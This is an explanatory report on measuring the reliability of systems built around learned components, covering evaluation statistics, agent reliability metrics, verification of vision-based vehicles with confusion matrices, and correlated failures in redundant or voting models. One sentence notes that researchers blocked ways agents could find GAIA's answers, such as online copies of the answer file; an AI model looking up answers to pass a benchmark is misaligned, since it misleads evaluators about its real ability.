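A test of 300 letters with ten runs each produces 3,000 marked labels. Ten runs on one letter reveal a lot about that letter and nothing about the letters the insurer will receive next month. How much the repeats are worth depends on how the variance divides:

SE = √((B + W / K) / n)

SE is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. There are n letters, each run K times. B is the variance between letters in the chance of success, p. W is the variance within a letter, the average of p(1 − p). More runs per letter shrink only the W part.

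Both routers have a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For the erratic router, all of the variance is between runs on the same letter, so the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, the same as for 3,000 independent demands. For the steady router, all of it is between letters, so the standard error is 2.3 points, the same as with one run per letter. An evaluator who treated the 3,000 labels as independent would report a standard error of 0.7 points for both routers.

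The evaluator can avoid this mistake without knowing B and W by averaging the K results for each letter, taking the standard deviation s of those n averages, and computing SE = s / √n. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper that reviews disputes about such measurements, cites Miller's warning that a standard error pooled over all answers is wrong because answers to the same question are not independent.

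They also give the survey statistician Kish's formula for the loss, the design effect 1 + ρ(K − 1). Here K is the number of runs per letter, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same letter, which equals B / (B + W). A real router will fall between the two extremes. With ρ at 0.5 and ten runs per letter, the design effect is 5.5, so the 3,000 labels give about as much information as 545 independent demands.

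Letters can also be related to each other. If the 300 letters came from 20 brokers who each use a template, the brokers are the independent units, and the evaluator should average by broker before computing the standard error. Didenko and colleagues cite a conventional minimum of about 50 such units, because the usual formulas tend to understate the standard error when there are fewer.

For a fixed number of runs, new letters are worth more than repeats. The table takes an average of 80%, a ρ of 0.5 and 3,000 runs in total:

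| Letters | Runs per letter | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.0 points |
| 600 | 5 | 1.3 points |
| 300 | 10 | 1.7 points |

But a new letter usually costs more than another run, because clerks have to label it. If preparing a letter costs c times as much as one run, about √(c × W / B) runs per letter gives the most precise average for a given budget. With ρ at 0.5, that is ten runs per letter if a label costs a hundred times as much as a run, and two if it costs four times as much. A pilot with, say, 50 letters and ten runs each gives a rough estimate of B and W.

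Researchers disagree about the value of repeats. Didenko and colleagues report a model by Žatuchin in which going from one run to 20 raised a coefficient of measurement reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. They also cite the Stochastic CHAOS framework, whose case for repeated sampling is that single runs miss fragile and rare behaviour. The two positions concern different quantities, since a few runs are often enough to estimate the average but not to find letters on which the router fails occasionally. A letter that it gets wrong one time in ten has a 59% chance of passing all of five runs, but only a 4% chance of passing all of 30.

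Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to avoid repeated runs, according to Didenko and colleagues, because this may only move variance from within questions to between them, where more runs cannot reduce it. If a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true/false questions, that chance has a variance of 1/12 between questions. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance rises to 1/4. The average score may also shift. The insurer should test the router at the temperature it will use in service.

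### Measuring the reliability of agents

An agent can vary in its route, its cost and the damage it does as well as in whether it succeeds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures in four dimensions, which they drew from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the main formula for each dimension:

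| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same behaviour on repeated runs | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Stable accuracy under changed conditions | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches results | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
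| Safety | Limited harm | 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations |

Consistency also covers the actions an agent takes and the resources it uses. Two measures compare the actions in each pair of runs, one by the mix of action types and the other by their order. The resource score is exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, calculated separately for cost, time and calls and then averaged. An agent with v = 0.5 would score 0.61. Predictability includes calibration, which measures whether, for example, tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time, and discrimination, which measures whether successes receive higher confidence than failures. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

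The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the study used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Further runs used five rewordings of each instruction, injected faults such as time-outs with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of data and tools. After each task the agent rated its own confidence, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged violations and their severity.

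Reliability rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to nil on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar types of action on each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled technical faults well, but some lost accuracy when an instruction was reworded. Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA, so a model could estimate its overall success rate but not identify which tasks it had failed. Recent models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

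Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, covers only the same 15 models. Its overall scores run from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0%. The most accurate agent has a discrimination score of 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than chance. If the insurer used that agent's confidence to decide which letters a clerk should check, the clerk would catch few more errors than by checking letters at random.

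The consistency score can mislead because an agent that fails every time scores well. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, almost as much as the 0.83 of the agent ranked first overall. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now solves it half the time has become more useful but less consistent. Progress on hard tasks may therefore explain some of the gap between accuracy and reliability. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but note that current agents are far from perfect and that two equally accurate agents can still differ greatly in reliability. The score is most informative when accuracy is equal, as it is for the steady router (1.0) and the erratic one (0.36 in the long run).

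With only five runs, the erratic router would score about 0.49 on average, because a few runs often agree by chance. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable. The preprint's outcome-consistency scores are also not comparable with the final ones, because the original formula wrongly gave zero to every task on which the five runs were not unanimous. The team corrected the formula after four readers pointed out the error. The team also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including through copies of the answer file online.

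Rabanser and colleagues name other limits: they used only two benchmarks, ran a single agent program on each, relied on a language model to judge safety, and chose measures that others might not. Temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The reasoning models kept their providers' default settings, so differences between them and the other models may partly reflect random sampling. With only 26 τ-bench tasks, the standard error of an 80% score can reach eight percentage points, however many times each agent repeats them.

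### When repeatability is worth paying for

More consistency can make a system less useful. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time, and that an agent that can take several routes may cope better with obstacles. Hydari and Iqbal point out that always choosing the most likely token can also make text repetitive. The insurer's requirement should therefore state which parts of the output must be repeatable. It can require the same decision and amount each time while letting the wording of the replies vary.

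Making outputs exactly repeatable slows the system down. In He's test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software and 55 seconds with the deterministic version, or 42 seconds after one improvement. He had made little effort to optimise the deterministic version. In *CORUN*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured losses of up to 74% in throughput (the amount of text a server produces per second) when large models used operations whose results don't depend on batch size.

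Their own system keeps the fast operations and fixes the batch size instead. It reads each prompt separately, then adds dummy entries to bring the batch to a set size, which was 256 in their tests. Throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with the slower operations. The dummy entries waste little computation when the server is busy, but with a single active request, the system was the slower of the two once the batch size exceeded 64. It suits large offline jobs such as evaluations better than a service that answers a few customers at a time. The guarantee also ends when the operator changes the chips or the software version.

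For the insurer, this makes deterministic serving most useful in testing, where engineers want to reproduce a failure or check that server load did not cause a difference between two versions of the router. It would help customers less, because two people with the same burst pipe will write different letters, and a deterministic router can still send one to claims and the other to complaints. Repeated runs on the same letter cannot detect that inconsistency, so the insurer also has to test the router on reworded versions.

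## How do a learned component's errors become failures of the whole system?

The product rule counts every misrouted letter as a failure of the insurer's service. In practice, a claims clerk who receives a complaint by mistake will usually notice and pass it on, which delays the customer by a day. If clerks redirect four in five misrouted letters this way, routing errors cause failures for only 1% of letters, and the service is 97.0% reliable. The product rule gives 93.1% for the same router accuracy of 95%.

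It also matters which errors a component makes. Suppose one router gets 50 letters in a thousand wrong by labelling complaints as claims, and another gets 50 wrong by labelling claims as advertising. Nobody reads the advertising, so the second router leaves 50 customers unpaid. The two routers have the same accuracy but different confusion matrices. A confusion matrix is a table showing how often a classifier assigns each label to items of each true class, and an architect can attach a consequence to every cell.

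The consequence of an error may depend on what the system is doing at the time. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) models a car approaching a pavement that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop only for a pedestrian. Out of 15 pedestrians, the classifier identifies 10 correctly, reports two as other objects and misses three entirely, reporting an empty pavement. Mistaking a pedestrian for an object does little harm until the last moment, because the car slows down for objects, but a report of an empty pavement makes the car speed up.

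At the highest starting speed, the car has to brake at all ten steps. The classifier must report a pedestrian or an object nine times in a row and then a pedestrian. The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 8.9%. (The paper prints 0.895, which should be 0.0895.) Slower cars generally did better because they had time to recover from a wrong report. Raising recall, the share of real pedestrians that the classifier reports, made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also to stop for nothing. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising recall or precision alone cannot satisfy all the requirements.

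### Errors that come in runs

Suppose a warehouse robot hits an obstacle if its detector misses the obstacle in three successive frames, and the detector misses it in each frame with probability 0.1. If the misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Successive frames show almost the same scene, however, so glare that hides the obstacle in one frame probably hides it in the next. If another miss follows a miss with probability 0.8, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, which is 64 times as high as it would be if misses were independent. The detector still misses 10% of frames overall if a miss follows a correct detection about 2.2% of the time.

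| | Independent misses | Misses in runs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames missed | 10% | 10% |
| Average length of a run of misses | 1.1 frames | 5 frames |
| Three given frames all missed | 0.1% | 6.4% |
| Three misses in a row somewhere in 30 frames | 2.5% | 36% |
| At least one miss in three given frames | 27% | 14% |

The last row shows that runs of misses can help. A system that fails on a single miss does better when the misses come together, because more of its journeys contain none. An evaluator therefore has to know how many errors the system can tolerate, and how close together, to interpret the error rate. A test set of shuffled images gives both detectors the same score, so the team has to keep the recordings in order and measure how long the runs last to tell the detectors apart.

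### Testing the model alone and in the vehicle

Much of the experimental evidence comes from driving, where developers commonly test a model twice. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), developers of lane-keeping systems usually test the model by itself first, then have it steer a simulated car along roads of varying length and curvature.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared offline and online testing on three public networks that turn camera images into steering angles. The offline test gave each network a fixed sequence of images and measured the average difference between its angle and the correct one, which was between 0.9 and 1.4 degrees on 5,614 real images. In the online test, the network steered a car in a commercial simulator, and a distance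 of 1.5 metres or more from the lane centre counted as a safety violation. The team ran more than 700 scenarios in about 350 hours of simulation.

Large offline errors always led to severe violations online, but many violations happened in scenarios where the offline error was small. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. In the offline test, the next image shows the road from the correct position whatever angle the network predicts, but in the online test that angle steers the car, so the next image shows the road from a slightly wrong position. A car that points one degree away from its lane at 20 metres per second drifts 35 centimetres sideways every second and reaches the 1.5-metre limit in just over four seconds. The average error does not show whether the network would correct such a drift.

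The team then looked for conditions, such as kinds of road or weather, under which the less resource-intensive test could replace simulation. They found none under which the two tests agreed with a probability above 71%, which was too low to justify skipping simulations.

Both tests used simulated images, so the team also checked those images against real ones. For two networks, the average errors on matched real and simulated sequences differed by at most 2.5 degrees in over 95% of cases. For the third, this held in only 66% of cases. In the rest, the network did worse on the simulated images, so some of its violations may be false alarms.

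A small error offline can thus hide a failure on the road. The opposite also happens, and a component error often does no damage. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, studied Pylot, a driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction of other road users' movements, planning and control. They took 100 simulated scenarios that ran normally, added random noise to the output of one module at a time, and repeated each experiment three times. The table gives the average share of runs that failed:

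| Disturbed output | Small noise | Medium noise | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: outlines of objects, by up to 10%, 20% or 50% | 3% | 6% | 19% |
| Prediction: paths of others, by up to 0.1, 0.5 or 1 metre | 1% | 17% | 45% |
| Planning: the car's own path, by up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 metres | 3% | 15% | 31% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the first, the network's output goes straight to the steering, so no later module can compensate for an error, whereas Pylot's planner can ignore a badly drawn outline around a distant car that will never cross its path. Random noise is also milder than many real faults. Its errors may cancel out from one frame to the next, but glare or a badly mounted camera can shift the output the same way for seconds. The scenarios were also ones that Pylot could already handle. The percentages therefore probably understate the effect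 of real errors of the same size on a difficult road.

### Finding the part that failed

A test of the whole vehicle measures the behavior that matters, but it doesn't by itself identify the cause of a failure. One respondent to a survey in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) complained that the faulty part is hard to find from such tests, even though their outcomes are easy to obtain.

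A module can behave well and still produce a bad output because its input was bad. Wang and colleagues therefore judge each module on the input it received. A predicted path counts as correct if it matches the other car's true path shifted by the perception module's error. A plan counts as correct if it avoids all the objects as the earlier modules reported them, even if a real object is in the way.

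They applied these rules to collisions that two existing test generators found in six hours each. The team could not blame a single module for 47 of the 98 collisions from one generator and 190 of the 265 from the other, typically because several modules had erred before the crash. Replacing the worst module might not have prevented those collisions, and separate component scores would not have revealed them. The insurer can apply the same idea by rerunning a failed letter with a correct transcript. If the router now chooses the right label, the reader caused the failure.

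System tests can also mislead. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* gives the example of a car that rarely hits anything in tests because it often brakes hard, and so risks being hit from behind. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, criticise a common assumption that an autopilot that passes a critical test would also pass less critical ones. This assumption holds only if the autopilot chooses consistently between ways of handling a manoeuvre.

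### Replacing the network with its confusion matrix

The steering study needed about half an hour of simulation per scenario. A much faster approach is to replace the learned component with a small table of probabilities and calculate how the rest of the system would respond to its errors. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this approach on an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading, and a controller uses both estimates to steer. The system fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

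The analysts first divide the continuous world into a few states. They combine five position bands, each 3.2 metres wide, with three heading bands to get 15 states, then add the failure states.

They then run the network on images with known positions and headings, 11,108 in this case, and count its answers in a confusion matrix. Dividing each count by its row total gives probabilities. For heading, the result is:

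| True heading | Reported as left | Reported as straight | Reported as right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% | 2,101 |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% | 7,035 |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% | 1,972 |

These rows and a similar table for position replace both the camera and the network. Whenever the aircraft in the model is heading right, for example, the controller receives "right" with probability 0.516 and "straight" with probability 0.377. The size of the table does not depend on the number of parameters in the network.

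The analysts describe the controller and the aircraft's movements with ordinary rules. If the estimated position is "centred" and the estimated heading is "left", the controller steers right. If a centred, straight aircraft steers right, it moves one band to the right and heads right. Together, the tables and rules form a Markov chain, as in Cheung's model of programs with loops.

Finally, the probabilistic model checker PRISM computes the probability that the chain reaches a failure within a given number of moves. It accounts for all possible journeys, whereas a simulator samples them.

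Păsăreanu and colleagues plot their results for a range of horizons. For an aircraft that starts centred and straight, calculating the first three moves from their printed model gives a 0.9% probability of leaving the taxiway and a 1.7% probability of turning too far. The network has only an 18% probability of getting all six estimates right in those moves, but the aircraft avoids failure 97.4% of the time because the controller can correct an earlier mistake at each move.

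The calculation also shows which errors to fix. More than 99% of the risk of leaving the taxiway within three moves is on the right. The network often reports that an aircraft is heading left when it is heading straight, so the controller steers right. The aircraft then heads right, the heading that the network recognises worst. More training images of aircraft heading right might therefore improve safety more than a general rise in accuracy would, which cannot be inferred from the overall heading accuracy of 70%.

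The team also modelled a runtime monitor, which checks inputs or outputs during operation. This one checks for patterns of activity inside the network that accompanied large errors in earlier tests. If it rejects an image, the system takes another, and it stops trying after ten rejections in a row. About 82% of the images pass. On those, heading accuracy rises from 70% to 76% and position accuracy from 62% to 66%. When a failure takes several errors, small gains in accuracy can greatly reduce the risk of failure. Here, the three-move risks fall by more than half, to 0.4% for leaving the taxiway and 0.8% for turning too far.

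### How far to trust the calculated probability

The probabilities in the table are estimates. The 37.7% in the bottom row comes from 1,972 images, so its 95% confidence interval is about 35.6% to 39.9%. Only 398 images show the aircraft in the leftmost band, and the network classifies 38.2% of these as centred, with an interval of roughly 33% to 43%. Data tends to be scarcest at the edges of the taxiway, where an error is most dangerous.

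Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second tool, FACT, to carry this uncertainty through to the system. FACT takes the raw counts instead of the probabilities and returns a confidence interval for the probability of failure. At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the intervals were narrower for the system with the monitor. But FACT could not get beyond three moves within two hours, while PRISM could analyse a horizon of 30 steps in under a tenth of a second. To reach three moves, the team left out every transition that the test images had never produced, although a check on a shorter horizon suggested that this made little difference.

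The intervals cover only the uncertainty from using a limited number of images. The analysis assumes that the test images are independent samples of the images the camera will capture in use, and that the mix of those images never changes. The second assumption is doubtful at a new airport or in another season. The analysis also treats position and heading errors as independent.

For safety, the most worrying simplification may be that the chain treats each error as independent of the previous ones. An aircraft on the centre line needs at least three wrong steering decisions to leave the taxiway, and the quickest way off is three in a row, like the robot's three misses. If a wet patch on the tarmac makes the network misread one image, it may well make it misread the next, so the true risk could be many times the calculated one. The model also treats the monitor's rejections as independent,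 which gives ten in a row a probability of about one in 30 million, but a dirty lens could cause all ten.

### Conservative perception models

A subtler problem is that a detector's performance changes gradually with distance, and using one probability per band hides the change within each band. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single probability with a range wide enough to account for both this change and limited data. Its example is a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle.

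They divide the distance to the obstacle into bands and compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. To be 95% confident in all 20 bands at once, for example, they would need 99.75% confidence in each, since the 20 chances of being wrong add up to at most 5%. They then fit a smooth curve of detection rate against distance and widen each interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes within the band. If the interval for one band is 70% to 80% and the curve falls by 15 points across it, the range becomes 55% to 95%. The model checker looks for the best and worst cases within all these ranges, so its answer is also a range.

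The team tested the method in a driving simulator with a widely used object detector, YOLO11. They collected 181,000 images at a constant speed to build the models, then had the car approach the obstacle 500 times from 50 metres at 20 metres per second. It crashed 330 times, so the true crash probability was probably between 62% and 70%. Models with a single probability per band never included the true value at any band width. Models with confidence intervals but no widening included it only when the bands were narrow, while the full method always included it.

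This is good evidence that single estimates can give false precision, though it comes from one manoeuvre in one simulator. The ranges were sometimes very wide, and a finding that a system is between 10% and 90% safe would be of little use. Narrower bands need less widening, but each contains fewer images, so its confidence interval grows. The guarantee also depends on the fitted curve capturing at least as much change within each band as really occurs. The proof treats detections in successive frames as independent once the distance is known, so it does not cover glare that lasts for several frames.

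### Separate models for separate conditions

When errors cluster because of an identifiable condition, such as darkness, the analyst can include that condition in the model. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits the taxiway images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones.

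They built a confusion matrix and a Markov chain for each condition and defined a scenario as 20 steps in one of them. The result of each scenario is a small matrix that gives the probability of ending in each state from each starting state. To analyse a journey from light into dark, they multiply the two matrices. The table shows the worst-case probability of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight:

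| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled row uses one matrix for all images, as in the earlier study, which is equivalent to assuming that the light is chosen at random again at every step. The resulting 30.7% is about ten times too high for a bright journey and far too low for a dark one. An operator who saw only that number might stop using a system that works fairly well by day, or keep using it at dusk.

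Often nobody knows in advance in what order the conditions will come. For this case, Watson and colleagues prove a general bound. Suppose that every scenario, started from a situation that meets a certain condition, fails with probability at most ε and otherwise leaves the system in a situation that meets the same condition. Then k scenarios in any order fail with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

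For bright scenarios, the condition holds with ε = 0.01, so a sequence of ten fails with a probability of at most 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, ε = 0.306, which raises the bound to 52% for two scenarios and 84% for five. The bound is safe but loose, and it is useful mainly when each scenario is already reliable.

Their second example, a model of a small racing car, shows how an operator might use such results. The car never failed on straight track. Its worst-case probability of failure was 6.9% over four right-hand turns and 33.8% over four left-hand turns. The operator could allow clockwise circuits but require more work on the car before allowing counterclockwise ones. Watson and colleagues advise caution about the absolute numbers because both models heavily simplify the real systems. The comparisons between conditions are probably more trustworthy.

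### Comparing designs with a Bayesian network

The methods so far analyse one design in detail. An architect who is still choosing between designs may want a rougher answer. *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) proposes a method for this, Modeling Uncertainty During Design (MUDD). It represents the architecture as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what and each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its inputs.

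One example compares two designs for the part of a self-driving car that interprets camera images. Both detect objects, estimate depth and assign every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian (segmentation), then send the results to a planner. In the end-to-end design, the three tasks share one base network, so a gap in its training affects them all. In the component-based design, each task has its own network, and the planner combines the results.

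Every node has either low or high uncertainty. Each learned component has a source of epistemic uncertainty, from gaps in its training data, and one of aleatoric uncertainty, from chance events on the road. Serban and colleagues measured both on a public dataset of street scenes. They set the threshold for high uncertainty at the lowest uncertainty of any misclassified test image. This threshold is strict, because many correct classifications also exceed it, but they considered that appropriate for a safety-critical system.

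They then set the aleatoric uncertainty of depth estimation to high, to represent chance events that make the task difficult. The probability of an uncertain plan was about 10% lower for the component-based design than for the end-to-end design. To see how far this result depended on their measurements, they varied the probability that such events make the depth estimate uncertain. The component-based design was better up to a probability of about 0.7, and the end-to-end design was better above that. When they also raised the epistemic uncertainties, the end-to-end design became better at a lower probability. They still favour the component-based design for places with few surprises, such as a warehouse, arguing that more training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

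The reversal is more informative than the 10% because it shows which quantity the architect needs to measure before choosing. But the reversal may depend on how the tables describe the planner. In the component-based design, the probability of an uncertain plan is 34% if one of the three tasks is uncertain, 66% if two are and 100% if all are. A planner that relied mainly on depth would need a different table, which might change the comparison's result.

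Following the printed formula literally would not reproduce the calculation. The formula multiplies the probabilities of the components and their sources of uncertainty into a single joint term but omits the planner's own probability table. The correct calculation includes that table and sums these products over every combination of the unfixed values. In the component-based design, eight other nodes feed into the plan, so there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations.

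The sum matters because neither of its terms alone gives the right probability. Under high aleatoric uncertainty, the depth estimate is uncertain with probability 0.51 if the epistemic uncertainty is low and 1 if it is high. If the epistemic uncertainty is high 20% of the time, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 1, or about 61%. Serban and colleagues used a software library for Bayesian networks, which normally computes this sum, so the error in the formula may not have affected their results.

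The method has been demonstrated only this once, and the paper does not compare its predictions with observed failures. Two levels of uncertainty are coarse, and an uncertain plan is not the same as a crash. A Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot represent how a car's steering changes the next image, which caused the failures that offline tests missed. The method suits the insurer's service better because letters mostly move through it in one direction. The service's architect would only have to replace the rescan loop with a fixed number of attempts, each with its own nodes.

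## How much do redundant models, checkers and fallbacks improve reliability?

If the insurer cannot make the router accurate enough, it can add something to catch the router's errors. It could take a vote among several routers, have a second model review each label, let a monitor pass doubtful letters to a clerk, or add a few fixed rules that block the most harmful mistakes. Each option costs money and helps only if the added part works on the letters the router gets wrong.

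### Two components that each fail on 5% of demands

Suppose two routers each mislabel 5% of letters. If they fail independently, both mislabel only 0.25% of letters, as the parallel formula gave. The general formula adds a term for failure correlation:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The correlation φ is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when the two components always fail together. With φ = 0.6, the joint failure rate is 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 3.1%, about twelve times the rate for independent failures. When the first router fails on a letter, the second also fails on it 62% of the time.

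When the two components have equal failure rates, adding the second gives 1 − φ times the improvement it would give if their failures were independent. With φ = 0.6, a second router would raise the insurer's service from 93.1% to 95.0%, instead of the earlier 97.7%. Reaching even 95.0% requires a way to always pick the right label when the routers disagree.

Without any assumption about dependence, the joint failure rate must lie between two limits, known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

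max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

For the two routers, this means a joint failure rate anywhere from 0% to 5%. The second router might remove every failure or none, and only data on how often both fail together can narrow the range.

When every part in a series has to succeed, positive correlation between failures helps, because failures that fall on the same demands leave more demands on which everything works. For the insurer's reader, router and payment module, the lower bound on reliability is 0.98 + 0.95 + 0.9999 − 2, or 93.0%, and the upper bound is the router's 95%. The product rule, which assumes independence, gives 93.1%, which is close to the worst case provided the insurer measured each part on the inputs it gets in operation. Assuming independence is much riskier for a backup than for the original chain.

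The correlation φ can be misleading when the components' failure rates differ. If one component fails on 5% of demands and the other on 1%, φ cannot exceed 0.44, even if the first component fails every time the second does. An evaluator should therefore also report the joint failure rate.

### How strongly do language models fail together?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. Part of the agreement must come from the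 questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Whatever the cause, a check that compares two models' answers cannot detect an error they share.

These percentages start from cases where both models have already failed. How often that happens is a separate question, which Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested on 18,000 missions. In each mission, one language-model agent handed its work to another. The tasks came from retail and finance, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a watchlist, and ordinary program code judged whether each agent had met its requirements. The team registered its hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before collecting results. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, while the second varied:

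| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 0.92 |
| Smaller model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 0.75 |
| Model from another company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 0.82 |

When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Using different models weakened the association between their failures. The team had also predicted that using models from different companies would weaken it further, but found no consistent effect. The low φ in the middle row is partly an artefact of the smaller model's higher failure rate, so the team based its comparison on the odds ratio, which depends less on failure rates. The team reports that it chose this measure after seeing the data.

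A handoff is a series system, so both agents must succeed. The product rule, which assumes independent failures, predicted that both same-model agents would succeed on 38.1% of missions, but they did so on 59.7%. If the two agents had been alternatives with the same joint failures, at least one would have succeeded on 63.7% of missions, compared with 85.4% under independence.

Some of the shared failures probably happened because the first agent passed on bad work. But smaller experiments with agents that never saw each other's output also found strong dependence, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

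The exact figures may not carry over to other systems. The main test used three small models that failed on more than a third of their tasks, with answers limited to 160 tokens. A secondary test used the stronger Grok 4.5 as the first agent. Grok failed on 33 of 1,901 missions, and the second agent failed on all 33. That gives a φ of about 0.53, though bad handoffs could explain the entire correlation. The three authors are independent researchers who wrote the agents' requirements, the scoring code and the analysis software. A scoring mistake could shift all the failure rates, but it would be less likely to create a difference between the three conditions. The authors have released their materials, so another group could repeat the test with stronger models. Until that happens, the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the 90% figure.

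### Voting

A vote helps if the outputs can be compared, most voters are usually right, and their failures seldom coincide. Three independent routers with 5% failure rates would give a wrong majority on 0.7% of letters. If every pair has φ = 0.6, the answer depends on how often all three fail together:

P(at least two fail) = 3q − 2t

Here q is the joint failure rate of a pair, 3.1%, and t is the rate at which all three fail. Given the pair rates, t can be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.1%, so the vote fails on 3.1% to 6.9% of letters. At 6.9%, no router ever fails alone, and the vote is worse than a single router.

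N-version programming, proposed in the 1970s, has separate teams write versions of the same program and combines their outputs by vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in an experiment that such versions often fail on the same inputs. Language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, so *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested for shared failures again, using programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest problems.

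In one study of model-written programs, among those that passed basic tests, a single program was fully correct with probability 0.88, a vote of three with 0.90 and a vote of five with 0.91. Five-way voting achieved 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% when one model wrote all five. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and varying the prompt hardly helped at all. Programs that looked different often shared a mistake. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most were based on the same misconception. No combination beat the best single model, which reached 0.98. The study left out the largest models, so it doesn't show how much voting would help them.

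A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model because it includes weak models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, compared with 90.5% for the best model and an average of about 75% across the models. Manrique and colleagues attribute the gap between the vote and the best model to correlated errors, and models that missed a question did choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But weak models may also have contributed, because every model had an equal vote and the weakest was right on only 57.7% of the questions.

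They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answers but voting cannot extract them. This figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because with four options per question, at least one of fifteen random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

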